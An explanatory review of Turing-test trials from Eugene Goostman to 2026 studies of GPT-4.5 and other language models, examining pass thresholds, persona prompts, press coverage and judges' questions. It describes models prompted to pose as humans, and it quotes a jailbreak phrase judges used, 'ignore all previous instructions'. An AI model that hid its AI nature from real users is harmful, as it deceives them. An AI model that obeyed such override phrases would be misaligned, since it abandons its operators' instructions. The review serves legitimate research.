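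During a later contest, a reader told the BBC that the programs were easy to spot because they never built on what the judge had said. The last contest, in 2019, had no human witnesses, and visitors knew they were talking to machines. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* notes that the organisers never declared a pass.

The most impressive percentage of the period came from outside the prize, at the 2011 Techniche festival, where judges and audience members cast 1,334 votes on a modified version of the chatbot Cleverbot and on real people. Cleverbot was judged human in 59 per cent of the votes on it, and the real people in 63 per cent of theirs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014). By those figures, Cleverbot passed under the majority rule and scored four points below the human baseline. In 2014, 30 judges questioned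 Cleverbot and real people, and none of the judges called Cleverbot human.

### Eugene Goostman and the 33 per cent

That later event made a different chatbot, Eugene Goostman, famous. Three programmers began developing it in 2001, and it plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah tested it and four other programs at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, the weekend of the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. News reports usually credit the test to the University of Reading.

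The event consisted of 150 three-party games. Thirty judges played five games each, one against each program, so Eugene played 30. Each game lasted five minutes, which the judge had to divide between the program and the person. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, report that Eugene "achieved a 33% success rate", or ten of the 30 judges.

The score sheets let judges mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. Warwick and Shah report that six of those ten judges marked Eugene as human and four were unsure. They counted both verdicts as failures to make what Turing called the right identification. The organisers' announcement, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, had described all ten as "scoring it as a human". Other programs' scores also included unsure verdicts. Cleverbot got 7 per cent, or two judges, although Warwick and Shah (2016) say in *The importance of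 a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that nobody took it for a human.

Warwick and Shah required a program to fool more than 30 per cent of judges to pass, taking the figure from Turing's forecast. If Eugene had fooled nine of the 30 judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed. The 95 per cent interval around its score runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the result can't show that Eugene's true rate was above the threshold.

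In 2012, Eugene Goostman won a similar contest at Bletchley Park, where 29 per cent of verdicts took it for a human. Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported 30 judges, 25 human witnesses and five programs. The organisers gave a more exact figure of 29.17 per cent. This cannot be a share of 30 judges, because eight would be 26.7 per cent and nine would be 30. It would fit seven verdicts out of 24, or 14 out of 48. If it was seven out of 24, one more mistaken verdict would have raised the result to 33 per cent.

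The two events also had different designs. According to *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, the 2012 event mixed 120 paired games with 60 two-party ones, and half of the 180 games were controls. The best program's scores from 2008 to 2014 (25, 29 and 33 per cent) are too close together, and rest on too few games, to show the steady improvement that Warwick and Shah describe.

### One set of verdicts, several results

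Warwick and Shah describe the ten games and report three mistakes from the other 20, which is enough to reconstruct how the judges classified the people paired with Eugene. The judges marked the person as human in 23 games and as a machine in five, and were unsure in two. The table applies the main pass lines to these 30 games.

| Pass line | Eugene's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% of judges fail to mark the machine as a machine | 10 of 30 (33%) | Pass |
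| More than 30% of judges make a mistake about either witness | 13 of 30 (43%) | Pass |
| More than 30% of judges mark the machine as human | 6 of 30 (20%) | Fail |
| At least half the judges mark the machine as human | 6 of 30 (20%) | Fail |
| Win rate of 50% | about 22% | Fail |
| Machine marked human as often as real people | 20% against 77% | Fail |

The 43 per cent figure comes from a stricter reading of "right identification", which requires the judge to be correct about both witnesses. Warwick and Shah mention this count but sensibly prefer 33 per cent, because the higher figure gives Eugene credit for games in which the judge recognised it as a machine but was wrong or unsure about the person.

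The win rate is an estimate because the judges did not have to choose between the two witnesses. Judges marked Eugene as more human than the person in three games and less human in 20, and gave both the same mark in seven. Counting a tie as half a win gives Eugene 6.5 wins out of 30. A judge marked Eugene as human and the person as a machine in only two games.

Eugene passes only if the threshold is 30 per cent and a judge who is unsure or wrong about the person counts as a success for the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) argues that the threshold was a prediction that the organisers turned into a scoring criterion. In June 2014, Shieber argued in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* that the test requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person, and that Eugene was not qualitatively better than other chatbots.

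The organisers defended the result in a statement reprinted in *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test* (Mols, 2014). They stressed that there had been more paired games than ever before, that outsiders had verified the results and that the judges could ask about anything. Mols was a judge at the event and was not fooled by Eugene. In their 2015 paper, Warwick and Shah add that five minutes was Turing's own figure and that paired games are harder for machines than two-party ones. These are good answers to anyone who thinks the contest was rigged or too easy, but they don't explain why 30 per cent should count as a pass.

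### A boy who could be excused

The other main objection was to the character. A 13-year-old writing in a foreign language can make grammatical mistakes, know very little and dodge questions without seeming like a machine. Nonsense from Weintraub's program could similarly pass as whimsy. One judge, who marked Eugene as human, asked what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene refused to answer "such a provocative question" and soon asked about the judge's job.

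Warwick and Shah reply that any imitator needs some sort of character, and that in most of the ten games Eugene never explained who it was. In their transcripts, it mentioned Ukraine in two games and being a boy in two others. But four of the six judges who marked Eugene as human also recorded it as a non-native speaker of English, and three of those four had seen no mention of Ukraine. The organisers had warned the judges that the human witnesses might include children and non-native speakers, so the judges already had a reason to accept strange English from a human.

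The human witnesses had no such advantage. The organisers asked them to be themselves without revealing who they were, and they wrote much less than the programs did. One judge asked a woman how many left hands she had. She answered, "The same as right hands", and the judge marked her as a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation. Warwick and Shah call this the confederate effect, after the contest term for a human witness. They had also seen it at Bletchley Park, and their paper *Human misidentification in Turing tests* includes transcripts from there.

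After the 2014 announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Eugene how many legs a camel has, and it answered between two and four, maybe three. Warwick and Shah argued in 2016 that such demonstrations are irrelevant, because a program online may differ from the one in the contest, and only the contest judges' verdicts count. They also conceded in that paper that a machine would probably not fool a jury of 12 experts often enough to reach 30 per cent, and that machines were a long way from keeping up a human-like conversation for half an hour.

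## Trials of large language models since 2023

Earlier contests had relied on a few dozen judges at a time. In 2023, Jannai and colleagues put the test online as Human or Not, a game in which players chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model given a persona prompt, then guessed which it was. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the game had more than 1.5 million players.

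Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, in 73 per cent when the partner was human and in 60 per cent when it was a bot. They therefore judged bots to be human 40 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human partners. The bots' rate was above the 30 per cent threshold from Turing's forecast but below the stricter thresholds.

With that many players, chance has almost no effect on the figures, but the rules still affect them. Jones and Bergen point out that players had only 20 seconds for each message, which ruled out complicated questions. Both people in a human pair were judging and being judged, so each spent part of the two minutes trying to show that they were human. The game also had no weak program to help identify inattentive players. If a third of the players had guessed at random, the rest would have called the bots human only about 35 per cent of the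 time.

### The two-party tests

Jones and Bergen designed an online test with these problems in mind. They recruited volunteers through social media, gave the judge and the witness separate roles, allowed five minutes and included ELIZA. The volunteers played 6,845 games, of which Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730. They dropped most of the others because the judge had met a machine three times in a row, often when nobody else was online. By then, such judges had started to assume that every witness was a machine.

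Judges called GPT-4 human in 49.7 per cent of games with its best prompt and in 6 per cent with its worst. They called real people human in 66 per cent and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 22 per cent. GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, never scored above 20 per cent, which was lower than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 one of the prompts from Human or Not, and it scored 21 per cent in 43 games, about half the bots' rate in the original game. The comparison is rough because the models were not all the same, but it suggests that the rules of Human or Not had helped the machines.

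Judges became more accurate with practice, which favoured GPT-4 in the comparison with real people. Of the 855 games with the best prompt, 709 were the judge's first, while real people mostly faced judges who had played before. In first games only, GPT-4 scored 51 per cent and real people 63 per cent, a smaller gap than across all games but still too large to attribute to chance.

The next trial, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, a preprint from May 2024, had a cleaner design. It recruited 500 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group served as the human witnesses, and each of the other four questioned one kind of witness: a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Each participant played only once, so no judge could be fooled repeatedly for the same reason.

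In this trial, judges identified GPT-4 as human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA. With roughly 100 judges per group, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly have been between 44 and 63 per cent.

GPT-3.5 scored 50 per cent, up from 14 per cent of 28 games in the first trial, which used an earlier version of the same prompt. This 36-point rise is hard to explain. GPT-4 gained about four points between the trials, and ELIZA gained none. If the paid judges had been more gullible than the volunteers, ELIZA should have gained too. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 between the trials, and Jones and Bergen had revised the prompt slightly, but neither change obviously accounts for the rise.

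The final version appeared in the proceedings of a computing conference in June 2025, with two more authors and a second experiment. In that experiment, undergraduates judged GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model given the same prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that they judged GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for real people. This was the first time in the series that a machine had reached the human baseline, the stricter of the two pass lines for a two-party test. The students called about three in four witnesses human, whatever the witness was. That tendency helped real people as much as it helped GPT-4o, so it can't explain why the machine scored level with them or slightly ahead.

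The main claim also changed between the two versions. The preprint's abstract called the results the first robust demonstration that any artificial system passes an interactive two-party test. The published abstract begins that sentence with "On some interpretations". The preprint should have included this qualification, because GPT-4 had scored 13 points below real people in the first experiment.

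### The three-party study

Judges in all these tests had to decide whether a single conversation partner was a human or a machine, with no other to compare. Jones and Bergen's next study had each judge compare a human and a machine at the same time, as Turing had proposed in 1950. They released it as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in May 2026. Most claims that AI has passed the Turing test are now based on this study.

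The 284 participants, 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, played 1,023 games. They were randomly assigned to be judges or human witnesses. Each judge held two conversations side by side on a split screen, knowing that one was with a person and the other with a machine. After five minutes, the judge had to pick the human, say how confident they were and explain the choice. The software delayed the machine's messages to imitate human typing time. The median game contained only eight messages.

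Jones and Bergen tested two models that were new at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without a persona prompt. GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA served as the weaker baselines. These are the win rates for both groups of judges together:

| Machine | Persona prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
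| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reprints the counts behind the GPT-4.5 figures from the PNAS article. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games against the Prolific judges and 74 of 107 against the students. Its combined record of 185 wins in 254 games puts the true win rate between about 67 and 78 per cent. Without the persona, it won 50 of 141 games, which puts the true rate between about 28 and 44 per cent. Jones and Bergen changed only the prompt, so the same model clearly passed with the persona and clearly failed without it.

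A few gullible judges can't have produced the 73 per cent pass rate of GPT-4.5 with the persona. Every game needed one judge and one human witness, so about half of the 284 participants must have been judges, and each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona fewer than two times on average. Each human witness was also paired with it fewer than two times on average, so one or two witnesses who seemed robotic can't have produced the result either.

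### What ELIZA checks, and what a score above 50 per cent adds

Judges who weren't trying would have produced a win rate near 50 per cent for every machine. The judges in the study mistook ELIZA for the human only 23 per cent of the time, which shows that most of them were trying. This matters for interpreting Llama 3.1's win rate of 56 per cent, which is close to chance. Without ELIZA, that figure could mean either that Llama was convincing or that the judges weren't trying. The figure also combines a win rate below 50 per cent among the students with one well above it among the Prolific judges.

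GPT-4.5's score does not depend on the check in the same way. Careless judges pull any win rate towards 50 per cent, so they would have lowered GPT-4.5's score. If a quarter of the verdicts on it had been random guesses, the other verdicts must have favoured it about 80 per cent of the time. Luck can't explain the score either. If every judge had guessed, a machine would win at least 185 of 254 games in fewer than one in a trillion experiments. Something in GPT-4.5's messages, or in those of the people it played against, made judges pick it more often.

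In a three-party test, the machine's score depends partly on the human it competes against, and a dull or evasive human is easier to beat. Jones and Bergen's 2024 preprint gave this as a reason for using the two-party format. The human witnesses in the three-party study were at least good enough to beat ELIZA 77 per cent of the time. But judges in the two-party tests had mistaken about three in ten real people for machines, so the three-party study presumably had some weak witnesses too. Games in which the judge chooses between two people would show how often one ordinary person beats another by a wide margin, which would help show how unusual the machine's 73 per cent is.

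### The persona prompt

The winning character was a 19-year-old, "a bit nerdy and introverted", who likes internet culture and video games. The prompt presents the test as part of an experiment the character joined on Prolific. For the student judges, Jones and Bergen replaced "Prolific" with "SONA", the system their university uses to recruit students, and changed nothing else.

The prompt without a persona is two sentences long. It states that the model is about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal is to convince the judge it is human. The persona prompt includes almost the opposite instruction: "You don't really try very hard to convince the other person you're a human." The models did better with the persona prompt. This may be because real participants have no need to prove they are human, so witnesses who argue that they are seem suspicious.

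The 19-year-old persona in Jones and Bergen's 2025 trial resembles one they had developed in earlier trials. In the 2023 trial, their software assigned more games to the combinations of model and prompt that were doing well. The winning prompt, Dragon, described someone young and "kind of sassy" who had heard about the game on TikTok, typed in lower case, was bad at maths and was not really going to try to convince anyone. For the 2024 trial they revised Dragon slightly, casting the model as a Prolific worker and adding recent news, a common American first name and a US city.

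Choosing a prompt this way is legitimate if new judges then test it under rules fixed in advance, and Jones and Bergen did preregister the three-party study. Turing expected somebody to prepare the machine for the game, even programming it to make mistakes in arithmetic. But the 73 per cent result reflects both GPT-4.5 and a character that people had developed over two years and several thousand judged games.

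Bergen drew a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. He said the models could appear human but perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so. The experiment only partly supports him, because the short prompt never asked the models to work out a character before playing. A Finnish team has since run a fairer test of that ability by letting the model write its own persona first.

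### How the press reported the result

The press covered the result twice, after the preprint in spring 2025 and after the journal article in May 2026. Some of the first reports noted the role of the prompt. Discover Magazine wrote that GPT-4.5 had won "only when instructed" to adopt a humanlike persona. Shein (2025), in *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, wrote that the model had "definitively beaten" the test but mentioned the persona in the same sentence. Moore-Colyer cautioned in Live Science that winning the game does not indicate "true human-like intelligence".

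The second wave of coverage was less precise, although journalists had a good press release from UC San Diego. It gave the win rates with and without the persona and explained under a separate heading how much the prompts mattered. It overstated one point, saying that nobody had previously found models that judges took for human as often as actual humans "using the Turing framework". That is true only if the phrase means a three-party test, because the same laboratory had already reported that judges took GPT-4o for human 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for people.

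Neuroscience News introduced the study on its *Turing Test* page on 19 May 2026 with the question "Has the boundary between human consciousness and artificial imitation officially dissolved?", although the study did not measure consciousness. Its headline described AI as having passed "for the First Time", some 14 months after the preprint had reported the same games.

In *AI has passed the Turing test*, published in The Week in June, Rao (2026) wrote that the test determines whether a machine can "show the same intelligence as a human being", a definition taken from The Independent. Bergen had said in the press release that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than brainpower. Rao quoted Jones on "the right prompts" and gave the scores of 73, 56, 23 and 21 per cent.

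BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (2026) listed the same four numbers. It also described the young, introverted persona and warned that the success might come from conversational style rather than general intelligence, which many reports did not do. But it left out the 36 and 38 per cent that the two models scored without the persona.

Omitting the persona can make the difference between model generations look larger than it was. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent with a persona and GPT-4o scored 21 per cent without one, so the 52-point difference reflects the persona as well as the model. When neither model had a persona, they scored 36 and 21 per cent, a difference of 15 points. In the two-party test, GPT-4o with a persona had matched real people.

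Another problem with BGR's headline is that the human and machine scores in a three-party test add up to 100 per cent. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games, so its human opponents won 27 per cent. That figure does not measure how reliably humans pass, since two people playing each other would each win half the games on average. BGR also mentioned an earlier pass by an AI in early 2025, almost certainly counting the same study's preprint as a second success.

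A day later, InternetUA's Ukrainian report *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026) stated in its headline that 73 per cent of people had failed to recognise the AI. The figure is a share of games, not people, and covers one model with one prompt. The article did describe the persona. It also quoted "the scientists" as saying that the Turing test is not a rigorous scientific instrument because it depends on a judge's subjective perception and on the human witness's behaviour. BGR's writer had made the same two points in almost the same order the day before, as a personal caveat. The journalist's comment seems to have been misattributed to the researchers in translation.

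The best of the later reports was Dolan's (2026) *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, on the psychology site PsyPost. Dolan described both prompts, gave the results for each and listed the dependence on the persona among the study's limitations. Dolan also covered the new part of the PNAS article, a repeat with 205 fresh participants and 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 per cent. But the headline overstates the result, since it refers to modern AI in general and the judges had preferred a few models playing one particular character.

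### Newer models and other formats

Segersven and Henttonen tested ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model named in any of these trials, in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail because much less Finnish than English is available for training, everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language, and most of the people who signed up already used language models and might know how they typically respond.

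In their format, the judge typed a question and saw the answers from a person and from the model side by side. The judge gave a final verdict after at least three questions, with an average of about five. There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The split was nearly even, but 36 games are too few to establish a tie.

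Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the description of the experiment that the human participants had read and asked it to write the persona, a prompt for a convincing imitator. They used that prompt in every game, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. A later model could apparently work out much of what it takes to seem human, the ability Bergen had doubted.

However, the rules may have helped the model. Matching the lengths of the answers removed one of the easier clues, and showing both answers together hid any difference in speed. Participants also had to answer someone else's questions while judging, much as in Human or Not, although this probably mattered less without a time limit. A cleaner comparison would use the same judges to test a prompt written by the model and one written by researchers.

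Other teams have changed the format. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a trial in which 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, with every participant acting as both witness and judge. People were sometimes mistaken for machines, and machines for people. The team took this as a sign that human writing can still be recognized, but no longer with certainty. With so few participants, the trial is better regarded as a pilot of the format than as a measurement of the models.

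Speech is still much harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system in English for human 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 26 per cent and real speakers 87 per cent. In Chinese, the best system scored 37 per cent and real speakers 70 per cent. Text models in the same period matched or outscored people. Reports that AI can now pass for human should therefore specify that this applies to text.

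The most demanding variant came in November 2026, when Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass for a particular person in front of people who know them. They built a system around a language model and ten years of one author's private messages, then recruited 20 of that author's friends and colleagues as judges. Each judge spent up to ten minutes in a chat room with the real author and the system, discussing a set problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The judge then said which of the two was the author.

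The system won seven of these 20 rounds. In ten further rounds, it competed instead against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges picked the system in seven. This is close to the comparison Turing proposed in 1950, between a machine and a man who were both pretending. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the system may be a better imitator than the author's friends, but these rounds don't establish that. Its true win rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent against the author and from about 40 to 89 per cent against the friends.

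Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the game itself as their main contribution. The set-topic rule favours any impostor, human or machine. It was partly meant to stop judges from asking questions such as what they had given the author for a birthday, which most people would try first if they suspected that someone else was writing a friend's messages.

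## How instructions and rules change the result

Two other teams that tested a language model in Turing's three-party game got much lower pass rates than the 73 per cent reported from San Diego. In their results, published in 2025, judges correctly identified an OpenAI model at least nine times out of ten.

### Two failures

Temtsin and colleagues complained that none of the studies claiming a pass had followed Turing's instructions precisely. In their own study, at the University of Canterbury, they followed the rules in his text and filled the gaps with ordinary scientific practice. They set no time limit and ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo competed with a person, and 37 in which a man pretending to be a woman competed with a woman.

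Only one judge mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human, a win rate of 3 per cent. The true rate is unlikely to be above 14 per cent. The result falls short of every pass threshold in use. GPT-4-Turbo is also unlikely to pass under the man-woman baseline, because it would have matched the men only if they had almost never passed for women.

The prompt may have contributed to the model's difficulty in passing as human. It told the model to play a Canterbury student and to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors, but people who write formally in a chat window usually take care with their grammar too.

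Restrepo Echavarría's ten games were simpler, and the judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Each game had a different judge and a different human witness. According to Giunti's reconstruction, the judge chatted with the two witnesses one after the other on WhatsApp, with seven minutes allowed, and the model used a single prompt throughout. When asked afterwards how they had recognised the machine, the judges said that it had answered more intelligently than the person. Restrepo Echavarría found it curious that ChatGPT, which had reportedly outscored 99.9 per cent of people on a verbal IQ test, failed a test of intelligence because its answers were too intelligent.

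Giunti replied that one unsuccessful prompt does not show that ChatGPT-4 cannot pass. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the Canterbury study, but it doesn't explain why the scores differed so much.

### Comparing the designs

The table sets the Canterbury study beside the two three-party trials whose organisers reported a pass.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen |
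|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Author of the persona | Researchers | Researchers | The model |
| Style requested | Formal, with frequent errors | Young, with slang | Casual, with hesitations |
| Length of replies | Two sentences at most | 300 characters per message | About as long as the human's answer |
| Timing of replies | Delayed | Delayed according to length | Both answers appear together |
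| Time limit | None | 5 minutes, later 15 | None |
| Machine's result | Won 3% | Won 73% and 56% | Won 44%, with 8% undecided |

GPT-4-Turbo's score of 3 per cent can't easily be explained by its being an older model, though Jones and Bergen mention the age of the models when they cite the two failures. In San Diego, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent of its games, and GPT-4o won 21 per cent without any persona. Either GPT-4-Turbo was much worse than ELIZA at passing for human, or something about the Canterbury games made machines easier to catch. The first possibility can't be ruled out, since GPT-3.5 had scored below ELIZA in the 2023 trial.

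The two-party trial of 2024 gives a rough idea of what a GPT-4 model can do with a better prompt. The judges' sensitivity (d′) in that trial was about 0.34. If judges with that sensitivity compared two witnesses and picked the one that seemed more human, they would be right in about 60 per cent of games, and GPT-4 would win about 40 per cent.

This calculation assumes that judges learn nothing extra from seeing the witnesses together, but they probably learn something. The two trials also used different versions of GPT-4. Still, the fall from 40 per cent to 3 per cent is too large to attribute to the three-party format without further evidence.

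### Which differences researchers have isolated

The prompt is the best-tested explanation for differences in win rates. Jones and Bergen assigned the machines to games at random, so they could compare the same model with and without a prompt telling it to adopt a persona. Among student judges, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 percentage points and Llama's by 19. Among judges from Prolific, the gains were 33 and 18 points.

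The models without a persona received more than the short instruction to convince the judge. Their prompt also included the instructions written for the human participants, a description of the interface, news from after their training had ended, and details that the people in the study would share, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses then offered to students. The persona prompt contained the same material, so the gains came from the character and its way of writing.

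In the 2023 trial, changing the prompt raised GPT-4's win rate from 6 per cent to about 50, and an effect of that size could explain much of the Canterbury result. But nobody has run the Canterbury prompt under the San Diego rules, or the reverse. If the two prompts produce win rates near 3 and 40 per cent with the same model and judges, about 20 games with each would probably be enough to show the difference.

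The time limit is a less likely explanation. The Canterbury and Finnish judges could both question the witnesses for as long as they liked, yet the Finnish judges did no better than chance. When Jones and Bergen tripled the time to 15 minutes, Llama still won 56 per cent of its games. A longer game might have lowered a weakly prompted model's win rate more, but they did not test this because they left out the versions without a persona.

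Recruitment matters more than one might expect. All six machines in the San Diego study did worse against students than against people from Prolific. For the two models without a persona, the difference was enough to change the verdict:

| Model without a persona | Win rate, Prolific judges | Win rate, student judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 42% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 26% |

Neither Prolific figure is significantly below 50 per cent, so both models passed with those judges by the rule Jones and Bergen used for the persona versions. Both clearly failed with the students. A journalist who saw only the Prolific results could have reported that GPT-4.5 needs no persona to pass.

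That claim would have been weak, because GPT-4.5 played only 76 such games and its true win rate could plausibly have been as low as 32 per cent. The comparison between students and Prolific workers isn't a clean experiment either, because the two groups differed in age and much else, and the prompts contained different background details. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students shared more knowledge with one another, such as current slang and where to have lunch on campus, and could use it to check a witness.

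There is hardly any evidence on how rules about the length and timing of replies change the result. Each team used a different method to stop judges from spotting the machine by its speed or wordiness. Segersven and Henttonen say they don't know how much their rule on length helped ChatGPT, and recommend running the test with and without the rule. They defend it by arguing that a judge who picks out the longer answer has detected a quirk of the experiment. That is fair if the aim is to compare what the witnesses know about Finnish life. In a test of whether a machine can pass for a person, though, deciding how much to write is part of the task, and the software did this for the model.

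The human witness's instructions also vary. Turing's witness is there to help the judge, whereas those in San Diego had to persuade the judge that they were human. Against a machine these goals are nearly the same, since an honest person who convinces the judge has also helped. At the 2014 Royal Society event, witnesses had to be themselves without revealing who they were. This was further from Turing's instruction, because they had to withhold the personal details that would have been the easiest way to help. None of these trials compared one instruction with another, so the size of the effect is unknown.

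*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) sets out to compare rules directly, using an online platform with a simple version of the test and an enhanced one that differs mainly in letting participants hold two chats at once. It concludes that the interface, the choice of participants and the duration all affect the outcome. That seems right, but comparing two sets of rules can't show how much each rule contributes. To measure that, the organisers would have to change one thing at a time, as Jones and Bergen did with the persona.

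Repeating the original trials is also getting harder. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by the time of the 15-minute study, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59 per cent of its games, compared with GPT-4.5's 76 per cent against Prolific judges in the shorter games. GPT-5 may be a worse imitator, the extra ten minutes may have helped the judges, or the prompt may have suited GPT-4.5 better. Jones and Bergen had chosen that persona, partly on the basis of GPT-4.5's results, after it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, where GPT-4.5 and Llama were the strongest models.

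### Who deserves the credit for a persona

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with one prompt and 36 per cent with another, so some of the credit for the higher score may belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Critics had raised a similar complaint about Eugene Goostman, because its programmers gave it a character that excused its mistakes.

Segersven and Henttonen argue that a researcher who writes a persona contributes to the model's performance by drawing on their own knowledge of the culture, the setting and the technology. When a model passes only with an elaborate prompt, they argue, it is difficult to say how much of the result to attribute to the model and how much to the prompt's writer.

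Jones and Bergen answer that needing a prompt does not undermine the pass. They say that all AI systems need some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA also ran on rules a person had written. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting it was an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so it no longer needed the prompt, and that this should not change anyone's conclusion.

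The comparison with ELIZA supports critics of persona prompts more than defenders. Weizenbaum wrote the patterns from which ELIZA built its replies, and most people would credit him for a good reply. The argument about training has a similar weakness, because somebody would still have to decide that the model should behave like a shy 19-year-old.

A stronger defence is that the persona prompt only describes a character, and the model has to produce that character's answers to questions the prompt's author never saw. Llama received the same description as GPT-4.5, but its win rate was 17 percentage points lower, a difference that must come from the models. The persona also helped GPT-4.5 about twice as much as it helped Llama. Because the prompt's effect depends on the model, a score of 73 per cent can't be split into a part due to the prompt and a part due to the model.

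I think the disagreement mostly disappears once the claim is specific enough.

GPT-4.5 showed that it can play a part someone else has devised, but working out which part to play is a separate ability. The models without a persona were told that they were in a Turing test and given the same instructions as the human participants, yet they did not come up with a convincing way to behave. Jones and Bergen concede that this is significant. The Finnish trial tested this second ability more directly, because the model wrote its own prompt.

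The human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Giving half of the human witnesses this persona would test this. If coached people beat uncoached people about as often as GPT-4.5 did, its lead over real people would reflect the persona more than the model.

### What a failure can mean

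Because results depend on the prompt, a pass is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model's ability to pass for human is the highest win rate it could reach with any instructions. A trial with one prompt measures the win rate for that prompt, which can't exceed this maximum. A pass in a well-run trial therefore shows that the model can pass for human, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right instructions.

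Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also hide its ability to pass as human, because the habits it learns are a handicap in the test. A model that refuses to deny being an AI fails immediately, whatever else it can do. Superior answers would be an advantage in almost any other setting, but they led Restrepo Echavarría's judges to identify ChatGPT-4 as the machine.

In the San Diego results, GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, even though its command of English is clearly better. Some judges had picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. GPT-4.5 could be rude too, but it normally behaves like an assistant, and the short prompt did little to change that. In UC San Diego's press release, Jones listed "fallibility" among the human traits that models can show with the right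 prompts.

If the possibility of a better prompt excused every failure, no trial could count against a model, so how much a failure shows depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for a better prompt. Restrepo Echavarría tried one prompt in ten games, so the result is weak evidence about what ChatGPT-4 could have done with another. Jones and Bergen's 2023 trial compared many prompts, and even the best left GPT-4 well short of the human baseline. GPT-4's 49.7 per cent in that trial is therefore better evidence of a limit in the model than GPT-4-Turbo's 3 per cent at Canterbury, even though it is far higher.

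## Human judges and the questions they ask

Judges choose the questions and decide which answers sound human, so a pass rate depends on their habits and beliefs as well as the machine's ability. A machine that passes because of a better prompt can still fail when the judge is more skilled.

### Questions and reasons

In the three-party study, Jones and Bergen classified what the judges asked and how they explained their verdicts. The judges mostly chatted, making small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent (a game could fall into several categories). They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent of games, and in 13 per cent they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game. Only 12 per cent of games included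 a test of knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had expected.

Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions (such as "ignore all previous instructions"). They rarely used these tactics. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains many descriptions of what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on your face, so a model can easily produce another.

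The averages don't show that typing nonsense exposes a machine. The judges chose their own tactics, and those who thought of a jailbreak may have been better at the game anyway. The averages also combine games against ELIZA with games against GPT-4.5, and a tactic that exposes one may not expose the other. Researchers would have to assign tactics to judges at random to find out which ones work.

When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent of reasons), such as a typo, or the way the conversation went (23 per cent), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many cited only a feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when judges relied on how directly a witness dealt with questions, or on something the witness didn't know. One judge judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know "something that any AI should know".

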